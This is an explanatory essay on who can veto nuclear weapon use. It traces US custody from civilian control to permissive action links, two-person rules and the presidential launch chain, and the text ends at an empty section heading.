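# Human Vetoes in the Custody and Launch of Nuclear Weapons

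## Who can stop a nuclear launch, and whom they can stop

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, codes and communication links through which a state orders the use of its nuclear weapons and prevents their use without an order. Nine states have such weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The historian Wellerstein (2019) observes in *NC3 Decision Making* that in practically all of them, the right to order nuclear use appears to belong to one person, the head of state or government. But that person relies on staff officers, communications operators, guards, technicians and crews to carry out the order, and if enough of them fail to do so, no weapon will explode.

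A person or group holds a veto if they can stop the release or firing of a weapon, whether by right or simply by not acting. Some vetoes come from law or from the weapon's design. Many exist only because somebody has to do the work.

Custody means physical possession and guarding of the weapons, while launch authority means the recognised right to order their use. A sergeant at a storage bunker has custody but no launch authority. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) write in *Pressing the Button* that "authority is not the same thing as ability," and in most nuclear states the people with the authority to use the weapons rank far above those with the ability. American law has separated custody from launch authority since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act let the president transfer bombs from civilian to military hands, but Wellerstein points out that it contains nothing on who may order their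 use. President Truman refused such a transfer in July 1948. He later relaxed his position on custody but kept control over use, as Burr (2020) recounts in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*.

NATO also splits control of American bombs and the allied aircraft that would carry them, even at a single airbase. Under the procedure in *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US Defense Department manual, a NATO commander authorises the allied squadron to fly the mission, while an American commander separately authorises an American custodial unit to hand over the weapon. Until a valid order has come down both channels, the American unit keeps the bomb, but it may not decide to use it.

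### Always and never

A state wants its nuclear weapons to work every time the proper authority orders their use, and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver made this conflict, the always/never trade-off, central to the study of the subject. In his Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), he explained why a state cannot give up either goal. If an enemy believes that a clever first strike would leave the arsenal unusable, it has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. If the weapons are too easy to fire, one confused officer could start a war. Measures that reduce one danger tend to worsen the other. Predelegation, which gives commanders permission to fire in advance, makes it less useful for an enemy to kill the president first, but it also means more people could fire by mistake. Requiring an extra code stops a thief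 from firing a weapon, but it also stops a loyal crew if the code never arrives.

Feaver calls the two ways of striking the balance assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the weapons, or the means of unlocking them, at the centre. Under delegative control, commanders in the field hold weapons that they can physically use. Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* traces American custody policy from assertive control in 1945 to delegative control in the mid-1950s and part of the way back from 1959. The two kinds of control differ most sharply when orders stop coming from the centre. A force under assertive control then fails safe, meaning that nobody can fire, while one under delegative control fails deadly, meaning that its crews still can.

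Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, objects that the two labels obscure timing, which matters most. Any state that intends to be able to use its weapons must at some point give crews the ability to fire them. China appears to wait as long as possible, perhaps until after it has absorbed a nuclear attack. Narang conjectures that Pakistan keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime but would release them early in a crisis, for fear of losing contact with its forces. British missile submarines carry everything they need to launch year-round.

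Narang's point implies that vetoes expire. South Africa kept its six bombs disassembled, and political, military and scientific representatives all had to take part in putting one together. Any of these groups could block assembly, but they could do little about a bomb once it was complete and mounted under an aircraft.

### Where a veto can sit

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired air force general Shanahan (2025), lists the five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine as managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to act. All except planning include people who can stop a launch. Planners have no say on the day of a launch, but they can limit what a leader is able to order. According to Burr, American military planners for years drew up war plans that ignored presidents' requests for smaller options.

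- Officers who judge a warning decide whether a signal goes up the line as an attack. In June 1980 a bad computer chip twice produced false missile alerts in the United States. The matter went no further because control-room officers judged the alerts false, as Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, reports. These officers can remove the reason for a launch. They cannot stop a leader who wants one anyway.
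- Leaders may have to agree with one another, an arrangement known as shared control. In Israel, Wellerstein reports, the prime minister and the defence minister may both have to assent, and when one politician holds both posts another minister takes the second vote. China is thought to need the heads of two committees, but the same man heads both, so the check has no effect. Advisers whom a leader merely consults hold no veto.
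- Staff who relay orders confirm that an order is genuine and pass it on. Their refusal stops everyone above them, provided that the order has no other route down.
- Holders of codes come in two sorts. An authentication code proves that the sender has the right to give the order, while an enabling code unlocks the missile or warhead. In some accounts of the French system the president carries half of the codes and his chief military aide the other half.
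- Firing crews act last. At least one American submarine captain has indicated, according to Lewis and Tertrais, that he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order reached him in peacetime.
- Guards and maintainers can keep a warhead in its bunker or leave a missile unrepaired. Theirs is a slow veto, strong over days or weeks and close to useless against a weapon already on alert.

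Officials can in effect veto an order without openly refusing it. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy learned that American missiles were still in Turkey, although, according to his brother Robert, he had ordered them out three times in eighteen months. Nobody had openly defied him. Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, uses the episode to show how bureaucracies divert or ignore instructions they find inconvenient.

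### Protecting the ruler and restraining the ruler

Some vetoes stop subordinates from acting without the ruler, while others stop the ruler. A coded lock is plainly the first kind, since it stops a rogue crew but not the person who holds the code. The two-person rule bars anyone from being alone with a weapon or taking a critical step without a second qualified person. Its purpose is also to restrain subordinates, not the ruler. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* says the American motive for the rule in the late 1950s was to reduce the risk that a single deranged officer or unauthorised civilian would set off a weapon.

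Yet a rule that nobody can fire alone also lets either of two people refuse to fire. Restraint on the ruler is often a by-product of the ruler's precautions against everyone else, which helps explain why it is so uncertain. The people who could refuse have trained to carry out orders. Lewis and Tertrais expect that military discipline would lead them to obey in the vast majority of cases, and that they might obey even a completely irrational order during a crisis. American officers learn to refuse illegal orders, as Feaver told the senators, but a legal order can still be disastrous.

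Wellerstein borrows the political scientist Paul Bracken's image of civilian control as the safety catch and the military as the trigger. That was a fair picture of Washington in the early Cold War, when presidents several times resisted more bellicose military advice. In recent years the fear has been of a president who wants to launch when officers might not. Wellerstein asks those reassured by such officers why, if the country relies on their veto, it does not write the veto down. A serious answer is that a formal military veto would put soldiers above the elected leader. The United States has avoided that by giving the president sole authority to order a launch, without anyone else's consent. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, this formally settles civilian control but concentrates launch power in one person.

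Rulers cannot fully rely on their own protective vetoes either. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which the more tightly rulers restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to find workarounds so that they can still do their jobs. Rulers may not know about these workarounds. If a crew tapes a lock's code inside a cupboard, for example, the lock does little to restrain them.

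### The arithmetic of needing several people

Suppose that *n* people must all act before a weapon can fire. Let *r* be the probability that any one of them fails to carry out a genuine order, through refusal, illness or error. If their choices are independent, the order succeeds with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. Let *c* be the probability that any one of them would join an unauthorised launch. That launch succeeds with probability *c*^*n*. With both *r* and *c* set at 0.01, purely for illustration, the figures are these:

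| People who must all act | Genuine order succeeds | Unauthorised act succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.000001 |

Requiring a second person lowers reliability by about one percentage point but makes an unauthorised launch a hundred times less likely. That trade-off is very good for whoever holds launch authority, which largely explains why almost every nuclear state claims to use some form of the two-person rule.

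The same crew seems a weak restraint on the ruler, since it blocks only about 2 orders in 100. The value of *r* would presumably rise if the order were shocking. If each person refused half the time, a crew of two would fire with probability 0.25. But a ruler who had ten such crews and needed only one to obey would still get a launch about 94 percent of the time, because the probability that all ten would fail to fire is only 0.75^10, or roughly 0.06. Refusals at the bottom of the chain have to be nearly universal to prevent any launch at all, while a relay officer through whom every order must pass could prevent it by refusing alone.

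The closest thing to a historical check on the figure of 0.01 is the American programme that screens people for nuclear duty. Between 1975 and 1990 it removed 2.6 to 5 percent of them each year, most often for drug abuse, according to *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991). These people had become unfit for the work, but the figures do not show how many of them would have joined a rogue launch or balked at a real one.

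The weaker assumption is independence, meaning that one person's choice reveals nothing about the other's. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if this holds. Suppose an officer would join an unauthorised launch with probability 0.01, but his partner would then follow him half the time. The joint probability is 0.005, fifty times the figure in the table. If the partner always follows, the second person adds no protection.

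There are good reasons to expect such dependence among members of the same military. Dumas argues that training primes everyone for obedience in the same way. He also cites groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when members of a close group protect their consensus at the expense of their judgement. His extreme case is a missile submarine, cut off for months, whose deluded but charismatic captain controls the crew's sleep, food and news. Dumas thinks a full-blown case is unlikely, and recommends rotating crews and commanders to reduce the risk further. Research on guards supports the same conclusion. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used computer simulations to test three reasons the political scientist Scott Sagan had given why adding guards can reduce security: one fault may disable them all, each may leave the work to the others, and the extra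 protection may lead people to take more risks. The simulations supported two of the three.

Fear and loyalty also make people's choices depend on one another when the order comes from the ruler. An officer who expects everyone else to obey, and expects prison or worse for refusing alone, will probably obey, but may refuse if a few colleagues do so openly. The likely outcomes are therefore that nearly everyone complies or that a great many refuse at once, and an average refusal rate measured in quiet times is a poor guide to either.

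### What an arsenal is worth to a ruler

All this matters more when the ruler's aim is entrenchment, meaning a hold on power that is very hard to reverse. Nuclear weapons serve that aim chiefly by deterring foreign governments from bombing the regime, invading or arming its opponents, since they might face a nuclear reply. *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics*, a Wilson Center policy brief, argues that authoritarian leaders have concluded from events in Iraq, Syria and Libya that obtaining nuclear weapons gives them a much freer hand to put down dissent by force, and that giving up a weapons programme may be a death sentence.

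Nuclear weapons help a ruler against rivals at home mostly indirectly, since a nuclear bomb is a poor weapon to use on a crowd or a mutinous regiment in his own capital. But his opponents are weaker if they can no longer hope for help from abroad, and foreign governments and wavering officers will want to deal with whoever visibly commands the arsenal. Any general who took over the weapons would gain that advantage, as the plotters in Moscow had reason to consider in August 1991. A ruler therefore needs custodians who will obey him and nobody else. Custodians are the people who guard, maintain, unlock and fire the weapons, and those who relay the orders. Feaver told the Senate that the technology to remove humans from the launch sequence had existed for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought it foolhardy to use it. The underlying question in the recent argument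 about automation is whether a ruler who feared his own custodians would agree.

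## 1945 to 1977: Civilian custody and coded locks

The first American check on nuclear use was physical, since the people who would drop the bombs did not have them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the five-civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and in the last weeks of that year the army's wartime bomb project transferred its whole stockpile to the Commission. Supporters of the Act wanted to keep scientists working for the government and believed authority over such a weapon belonged with civilians answerable to the president. The armed forces would train to deliver atomic bombs, but they could obtain one only if the president told the Commission to release it.

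In April 1947 the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, had to tell President Truman aloud how many bombs were in the stockpile, about thirteen, because the written report left the number blank. None was assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly secret Pentagon study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

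In bombs of that period, the nuclear core was a removable capsule of fissile material that crews inserted shortly before use. The casing, which held the high explosive and electrical equipment, could not produce a nuclear explosion without the capsule. Whoever kept the capsules therefore held a veto, even if the casings were already at an airbase overseas.

### Truman's refusal

The military wanted both parts. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the armed forces to the Commission, wrote to Lilienthal that the forces could not be ready to use the bombs unless they had custody of them. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. When the two sides met in New Mexico in May 1948, General Kenneth Nichols, head of the military's atomic weapons organisation, argued that this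 complexity was a reason to give the military custody, because men who were going to rely on a bomb in battle must already have handled, assembled and repaired it.

Nichols also argued on principle that authority should run in one line from the president to the units that would fight. A task with two masters may not get done at the critical moment, he reasoned, through confusion if not ill will. This argument applies to any veto, and it leaves out the possibility that the first master might be wrong.

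The Soviet blockade of Berlin began on 24 June 1948. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but their atomic weapons stayed in the United States. On 21 July James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked Truman to transfer the stockpile, but he refused. In public he called custody a "proper function of the civil authorities." In a more guarded formal reply to Forrestal, he cited public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the state of the world. Forrestal understood from him that they might reconsider after the November election. Several of Truman's reasons ceased to apply over the next decade.

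Even in these years, civilian control was weaker in practice than in law. At one permanent storage site, known as Baker, the Commission had eleven employees, while the armed forces had about 500 people, including some 200 guards. Soldiers inspected and maintained the weapons under the Commission's supervision. Eleven civilians could hardly have stopped them from taking the bombs, so the veto depended on the officers accepting it.

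### How the Commission lost its veto

The president could override the Commission at any time, and from 1950 Truman did so in stages. After the Korean War began, he let the military store casings in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the Commission kept the capsules in the United States. In April 1951 he agreed to give the air force a small number of capsules. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, heard indirectly about the request for them and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided. The capsules went to Guam in June. By then, one of Dean's fellow commissioners was calling the Commission's custody "an empty concept."

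President Eisenhower enlarged the transfers in 1953 and again at the end of 1954. In August 1955 he made an exception for the largest weapons, those with a yield above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. These could go to military bases but had to remain in the Commission's custody. Civilian custodians therefore moved onto bomber bases, and nobody could put a live capsule into one of these weapons unless the custodian approved and was present.

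For a short time, then, a civilian at the airfield could stop a bomber from being armed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, complained that this slowed the force. Bombers evacuated hurriedly from a base would take off without their capsules and have to land again before they could attack. Two changes in 1956 removed most of this problem and most of the civilian veto.

In April Eisenhower approved an automatic handover. If one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, word would go to the custodians through military channels and they would release the weapons without a separate decision by the president. The Commission then began to appoint officers as its custodians, starting with the commanders of bomber bases and the captains of warships, so a captain could now have custody of bombs that the Commission's civilians were supposed to withhold from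 him.

In February 1959 Eisenhower ended the pretence of civilian custody at military sites by transferring all the weapons there to the armed forces, which gave them about 82 percent of the stockpile. The rest followed in 1967. By then the Atomic Energy Commission saw no practical purpose in keeping its share and calculated that giving it up would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year.

### Permission in advance

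The authority to order nuclear use was also spreading beyond the president. In 1956 Eisenhower authorised in advance the use of nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. The secretaries of defense and state approved standard rules of engagement, and an interim agreement with Canada covered flights over its territory. Predelegation was easiest to justify for air defence, because the defenders would have little time to reach the president and their targets would be hostile bombers over or near North America. Eisenhower later approved wider instructions that let certain senior commanders order a nuclear reply if an attack had cut them off from him.

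Predelegation mattered more once the military also had custody. By 1959 some American commanders had both complete weapons and permission to use them in stated circumstances, so the main check on a lawful launch was their own judgement of whether those circumstances had arisen. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) quotes a general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The general said he used to worry that Power was not stable.

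In the newer "sealed-pit" weapons, the fissile material was permanently inside, so there was no capsule to lock away. For some of them, a custodian could instead hold back an arming plug, a small part the weapon needed to detonate. But even inserting the plug took too long for weapons kept at the highest readiness.

### The airfields of 1960

In December 1957 the NATO governments agreed to place stocks of American warheads in Europe for use by allied forces. The warheads would stay in American custody. Officials took this to mean that nobody could obtain one without authorisation except by an act of force, but they did not specify how much force.

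The custody rule imposed a real check on slower weapons. An American custodian kept the capsule or plug of an artillery rocket until a genuine order came. Jupiter and Thor missiles, however, had their warheads already attached, and a launch required both an American and an allied key. Each allied squadron judged nuclear-capable kept two aircraft loaded with American bombs and ready to take off within fifteen minutes.

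Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy disagreed over whether this was still American custody. At a secret hearing on 2 February 1960, Representative Chet Holifield accepted that guarding a bomb on a parked aircraft was nearly as good as guarding it in a bunker, but he thought American possession ended when the aircraft took off. Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman, believed that the United States was already sharing possession when the bomb was attached. The Pentagon and the State Department held that the United States kept custody in both cases. A New York newspaper had the story by the next morning, as Ramey recounts in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, and Eisenhower had to discuss it with reporters that day.

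Holifield led a group from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy round the NATO bases in November and December 1960. He later described the tour in a closed hearing with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (*Executive Session*, 1962). Holifield said that, for practical purposes, the allies had the weapons and the United States had "just a token custody." One base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. In an often-told story about the tour, whose details are uncertain, a lone eighteen-year-old American with a carbine was guarding a loaded allied aircraft. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist travelling with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

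Agnew suggested an electronic lock with a master control in American hands. At the time, Holifield worried about espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments, and about the seizure of weapons in something like a "Colonel's Revolt." The group's report reached Washington early in 1961, as John F. Kennedy was taking office. In it, the group questioned whether the alert procedures were legal, accused the Pentagon of keeping Congress uninformed, and recommended a "permissive action link" on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

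Kennedy also wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to the allies "actually conformed to law," according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In May 1961 he allowed further deliveries of weapons for American forces but stopped new deliveries for allied forces. He let the allied deliveries resume in April 1962, in a directive that also told the Commission to develop the locks.

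### Wiesner's four objectives

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to putting locks on all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces. Attached was a memorandum of 29 May by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, who pointed out that people wanted the lock for different reasons. He set out four objectives, in rising order of technical difficulty:

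1. to protect the weapons from a single psychotic individual;
2. to satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces at a time of high tension or in actual combat;
4. to ensure that the weapons would be useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized them by force.

Wiesner wrote that existing measures had already met the first objective, at least in part. The fourth could not be met until somebody developed a weapon that would destroy itself if a thief tampered with the lock. He thought the available hardware would probably be decisive against lone psychotics and would "certainly deter" unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons.

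The third objective went well beyond the concerns of Holifield's group because it included "our own" forces. A guard can deal with one deranged man and a treaty can settle who owns a bomb, but neither is much use against a cut-off American unit whose officers sincerely believe they must fire to survive.

Wiesner gave Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered the Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. It would cost about $3 million and be finished in June 1963. The broadest added American weapons throughout the NATO area, including those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and be finished in August 1964. Wiesner said even this was cheap enough for the president to decide on policy grounds alone, and Kennedy chose the broadest option.

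He had now gone further than the committee that first asked for locks. At the September 1962 hearing, Holifield objected to putting them on weapons aboard American ships or otherwise held only by American forces, because he thought they would only cause delay. Lemnitzer agreed, warning that American troops might be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or communications failed. "We can be disarmed in effect," he told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to Bellovin, the military also opposed the locks because it resented the suggestion that American officers could not be trusted.

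Wiesner had anticipated the practical objection, writing that the lock was simple and would not make the weapon itself less reliable. The difficulty was getting the unlocking number to the unit, but he argued that any force that waits for orders must already have a channel that can carry a "go" code. If necessary, headquarters could also release the number to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the weapons to their 1962 level of readiness.

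The first part of this answer is sound in principle, although a base that relied on local telephone lines was a poor example of it. The second part is a large concession. Headquarters would be most tempted to release the codes early in a grave crisis, for fear of losing contact later, but that is exactly when the third objective requires the weapons to stay locked. A lock whose code is released in advance still protects well against peacetime accidents and madmen, but it does little to stop a frightened unit on the edge of war.

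In Bellovin's account, the generals came to accept the locks because they could then put nuclear weapons close to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) placed the project among the most urgent in the country.

### What the locks do

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that must be open before anyone can arm the weapon. It is meant to stop people without the code from setting off the weapon deliberately, whereas safety devices keep fire, lightning or a crash from setting it off by accident. PAL codes are therefore secret. A modern weapon's safety system responds only to a particular signal of human intent, but that signal need not be classified because it only has to be a pattern that no accident would produce.

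The first equipment varied by weapon. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so they got a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The arming plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, were to go into safes that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. Wiesner had no specific proposal for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to carry and likely to be very near the enemy.

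Later designs went by letters. The last column of the table gives the chance that ten different guesses would include the right code.

| Type | Digits in the code | Main features | Chance with ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3, later 4 | Mechanical; two people can each know half of a four-digit code | 1 in 100, later 1 in 1,000 |
| Category A | 4 | Electromechanical, for missiles | 1 in 1,000 |
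| Category B | 4 | For bombs; crews can operate it from some cockpits; later models limit the number of tries | 1 in 1,000 |
| Category C | 6 | Limited tries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Category D | 6 | Several codes with different functions; limited tries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Category F | 12 | Similar to D, with a longer code | 1 in 100 billion |

A code of *d* decimal digits has 10^*d* possible values, so someone who knows nothing about it and makes *k* different guesses succeeds with probability *k*/10^*d*. For a four-digit code and ten guesses, that is 10/10,000, or 0.001. Without a limit on tries, that person could try every value and be certain to succeed. A longer code makes each guess less likely to be right, and a limit keeps the guesses few. On the later locks, too many wrong codes make the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilds it.

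A code split between two people protects much less against either of them than against an outsider. An outsider with ten guesses at a four-digit code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. An officer who already knows two of the digits has only 100 possibilities to try, so his chance with ten guesses is 1 in 10. This is one reason to have the two people who share a code watch each other, as the two-person rules require.

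Locks in categories D and F accept multiple codes. One code can unlock a particular group of weapons and leave the rest locked, so a leader can release a few weapons without giving the army the use of all of them. Other codes are used for testing and training, relocking a weapon, or replacing an old code. If an officer who knows a code deserts, headquarters can change it.

Some weapons also have a command-disable feature, which lets their custodians make them unusable, for instance when enemy troops are about to overrun the site. This gives the custodians a veto that even the president cannot quickly reverse, but only if they can trigger the feature without a code from above.

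Designers put the lock deep inside the weapon because someone could tamper with a lock on the outside. The two weapons laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos, tried to place it where nobody could reach it without ruining something the weapon needs. Bellovin, a computer security specialist, generalizes this into a rule that any access control should block the one path every user must take. He found nothing in public sources to suggest that anyone could bypass the newest type of lock, but the internal designs are secret, so outsiders cannot confirm this.

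### Late locks and the eight zeros

Wiesner estimated that Kennedy's order would be carried out by August 1964, but it took much longer. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus, some American weapons in the region still had no PAL. In 1981 about half of the locks in Europe were still mechanical combination types. The navy, which could best argue that an order might not get through, kept coded controls off its submarine missiles until the 1990s and relied on procedures that involved much of the crew.

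Kennedy's memorandum dealt with NATO and did not cover the Minuteman missiles in silos in the American Midwest and West. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense until 1968, had coded locks put on them too. These locks blocked the launch rather than the arming of the warhead. Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later became a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the locks had provided no protection for years. He said Strategic Air Command feared a delay in wartime more than an unauthorised launch, so it kept every code set to eight zeros until 1977. By his account, the crews' checklist included making sure that the dials showed only zeros.

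The Air Force denied this, telling Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Bellovin presents the zeros as fact, but his slides date from a few months after Blair's article and contain no separate evidence. Blair's account is credible because he had worked with the equipment, described a specific routine, and gave the same motive that Lemnitzer had put to Congress in 1962. However, no published code record or checklist from the period settles the dispute.

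If he was right, the crews knew the code, so it did not matter that the chance of guessing a random eight-digit code at the first attempt is 1 in 100 million. The two-person rule would still have applied, so no officer could have launched the missiles alone. But civilian leaders who believed the lock kept crews from launching without authorization would have been mistaken, because they had let the command they meant to restrain set the code.

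### Who holds the number

A PAL transfers the ability to fire a weapon from the people holding it to whoever has the code. Wiesner noted in his memorandum for the White House that any level of command could keep the code, down to the American custodial officer beside the bomb. If that officer knows the code, the lock stops a thief or an allied pilot but not him. If only NATO's commander has it, the lock also stops the officer. If the code stays in Washington, the lock stops the commander as well, but the whole force can then fire only if Washington survives long enough to send the code.

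The president does not keep the PAL codes himself. According to Bellovin, the card he carries holds codes that prove his identity, while air bases store the PAL codes in encrypted form. Crews therefore receive the means of unlocking through military channels, and some of the power that field custodians lose goes to the staffs who keep and send the codes. These staffs could withhold a code from the president. The custodians can still refuse orders, so a PAL helps a ruler guard against unauthorized use by a rogue colonel but not against an army that disobeys.

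A PAL also differs from the check that Congress created in 1946. The Commission's custodians belonged to a separate institution, with its own chairman and access to the president, and for a few years they could delay the transfer of capsules to the military. After 1967 no civilian agency had finished weapons to withhold, and the remaining barrier was a code sent down the chain of command.

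## 1960s onward: Two-person rules and the American launch crew

American rules require at least two people at almost every point where someone could touch, unlock or fire a nuclear weapon. The Air Force calls this the two-person concept. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gave its purpose as ensuring that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or its critical parts. Its replacement, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), sets the more modest aim of minimising and detecting opportunities for such an act.

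The two-person rule requires both people to have completed safety training, hold a certificate from the personnel screening programme and be assigned to that particular task. They must also know the task's safety requirements well enough to spot a wrong act promptly, and anyone who sees one must step in at once. If a lone person has had the chance to tamper with a weapon, others must report it as a violation, even if nothing happened.

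The two-person rule allows a team member to use a lavatory out of the others' sight, provided that it gives no access to the weapon. Two people who hold only interim certificates may not form a pair. When technicians shut down a missile launch centre for maintenance, two combination locks secure the entrance, and nobody may know both combinations. The rule has one large practical gap, because the pilot of a single-seat nuclear-capable fighter has no partner after take-off. The 2020 instruction bars pilots with interim certificates from flying these aircraft with nuclear weapons aboard, but allows fully certified pilots to do so.

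### A rule against unauthorised acts

In these manuals, a wrong act is one that departs from procedure or orders. One of the safety standards that the two-person rule serves calls for measures against deliberately arming or launching a weapon "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority." So once a valid order arrives, an officer no longer has a duty to stop his partner from firing, and he disobeys if he holds back his own key. In its 1996 manual, DoD used the term "use control" for measures that allow authorised use as well as those that prevent or delay unauthorised use.

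Personnel screening has the same two purposes. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the public affairs office of the missile wing in Wyoming, Wiese describes the Personnel Reliability Program as a check that people are mentally, physically and personally fit for nuclear duty. It removes those who might try to launch without an order and "those who would be less likely to turn keys when ordered." In the 1970s the Air Force took Major Harold Hering off missile training after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

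Screening may not reliably show whether an officer would be willing to fire. Crews practise launches every month in a simulator, where turning the key kills nobody. An officer who would balk at a real, unexplained order could pass every exercise, perhaps without knowing that he would balk.

According to Blair (2015), missile crews broke the two-person rule for years. The officers were supposed to watch each other throughout their shift, but they slept on duty and the Air Force tolerated it. In the 1970s Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so the command decided to officially allow naps, and it needed a way to replace some of the protection that a second waking officer had provided. Its declassified history for 1977 records that engineers removed the enabling code from the launch centres and installed a panel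 that required a code to unlock the missiles. Crews would receive that code only in the launch order.

These documents also support Blair's account in the dispute over the eight zeros. He quotes the June 1973 revision of a Minuteman technical manual, which has the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions." He says its launch checklist has no step for dialling in any other code, but that the March 1978 checklist does. The command's own history refers to the "independent launch capability" that launch centres had before the change. Blair's account is therefore very probably right, and the Air Force's denial is hard to believe.

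### From the president to the war room

An American president can order a launch from almost anywhere because a military aide, usually a major or a naval officer of equal rank, follows him with a briefcase known as the football. It contains a short list of prepared strike options. Knight-Boyle (2025) writes in *All the King's Weapons* that it also holds secure communications equipment, but Blair (2018) says in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that it does not. An aide who refused to open the briefcase would delay a launch but probably could not prevent it. The president can contact a command centre himself, and some presidents carry their identification card themselves.

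If none of the prepared options suits the president, he needs many more people to cooperate. Planners at Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, would have to devise a new strike. Lawyers and planners there, in the defense secretary's office and on the Joint Staff would then review it. A small strike could be ready fairly quickly, but Blair puts the general range at hours to days, compared with minutes for a prepared option.

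Before deciding, the president would normally confer with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other advisers. They can try to dissuade him, but he need not ask for their advice. Blair reports that in exercises and real missile alerts during the decade before 2018, word often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined the call, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

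Blair says that the defense secretary does not have to confirm the order. Many people believe this confirmation is required, which Blair suggests may be partly because a 1986 law runs the military chain of command through the secretary. The same law lets the president direct otherwise. If the secretary objects but the president insists, the order still goes ahead.

The order then passes to the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, where the ranking officer on duty is normally a colonel. Its staff ask the president for the identifying code on the card known as the biscuit. If the code is right, they turn his decision into an encrypted Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen war plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. All this takes a minute or two.

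The war room's staff have the strongest veto in the launch sequence, because the launch crews cannot act without a message from them. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president telephoned out of the blue to order a strike, he would expect the officers to ask why and bring senior officials into the conversation. He said their first response should be "we need more information" rather than a flat no, but they would have to refuse an illegal order.

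The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* is more pessimistic, arguing that nobody has the authority to stop the process once the president has given the right codes. This is correct for lawful orders, and Kehler's duty to refuse covers only unlawful ones. But military lawyers have already approved the prepared options for use in certain circumstances. An officer who considered one of them illegal would therefore have to argue, with the president on the line, that those circumstances did not exist.

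An officer's refusal in the war room might not be final. Strategic Command also holds the codes, as does the crew of a militarised Boeing 747 that can send the order directly to the forces. The president could presumably turn to them, or dismiss the officer and speak to his deputy. Unless those people also refused, the officer would only have delayed the order, though the delay could still matter because it would let senior officials find out what was happening.

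The head of Strategic Command has his best chance to object during the conference, because the war room normally sends its message straight to the crews and he receives it when they do. Blair thinks any attempt to cancel it would almost certainly come too late. If Strategic Command had taken over the war room's duties, however, its officers could withhold the message.

Officers would have far less opportunity to ask questions if warning systems indicated an attack. In some situations the head of Strategic Command may have as little as 30 seconds to brief the president, who then has six minutes or less to decide. Blair describes the officers as acting out a script in which everyone expects a nuclear response. Kehler's questions are a plausible safeguard against a president who starts a war when no attack has been reported, but they would be much less effective against one who believed a false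 alarm.

### In the launch control centre

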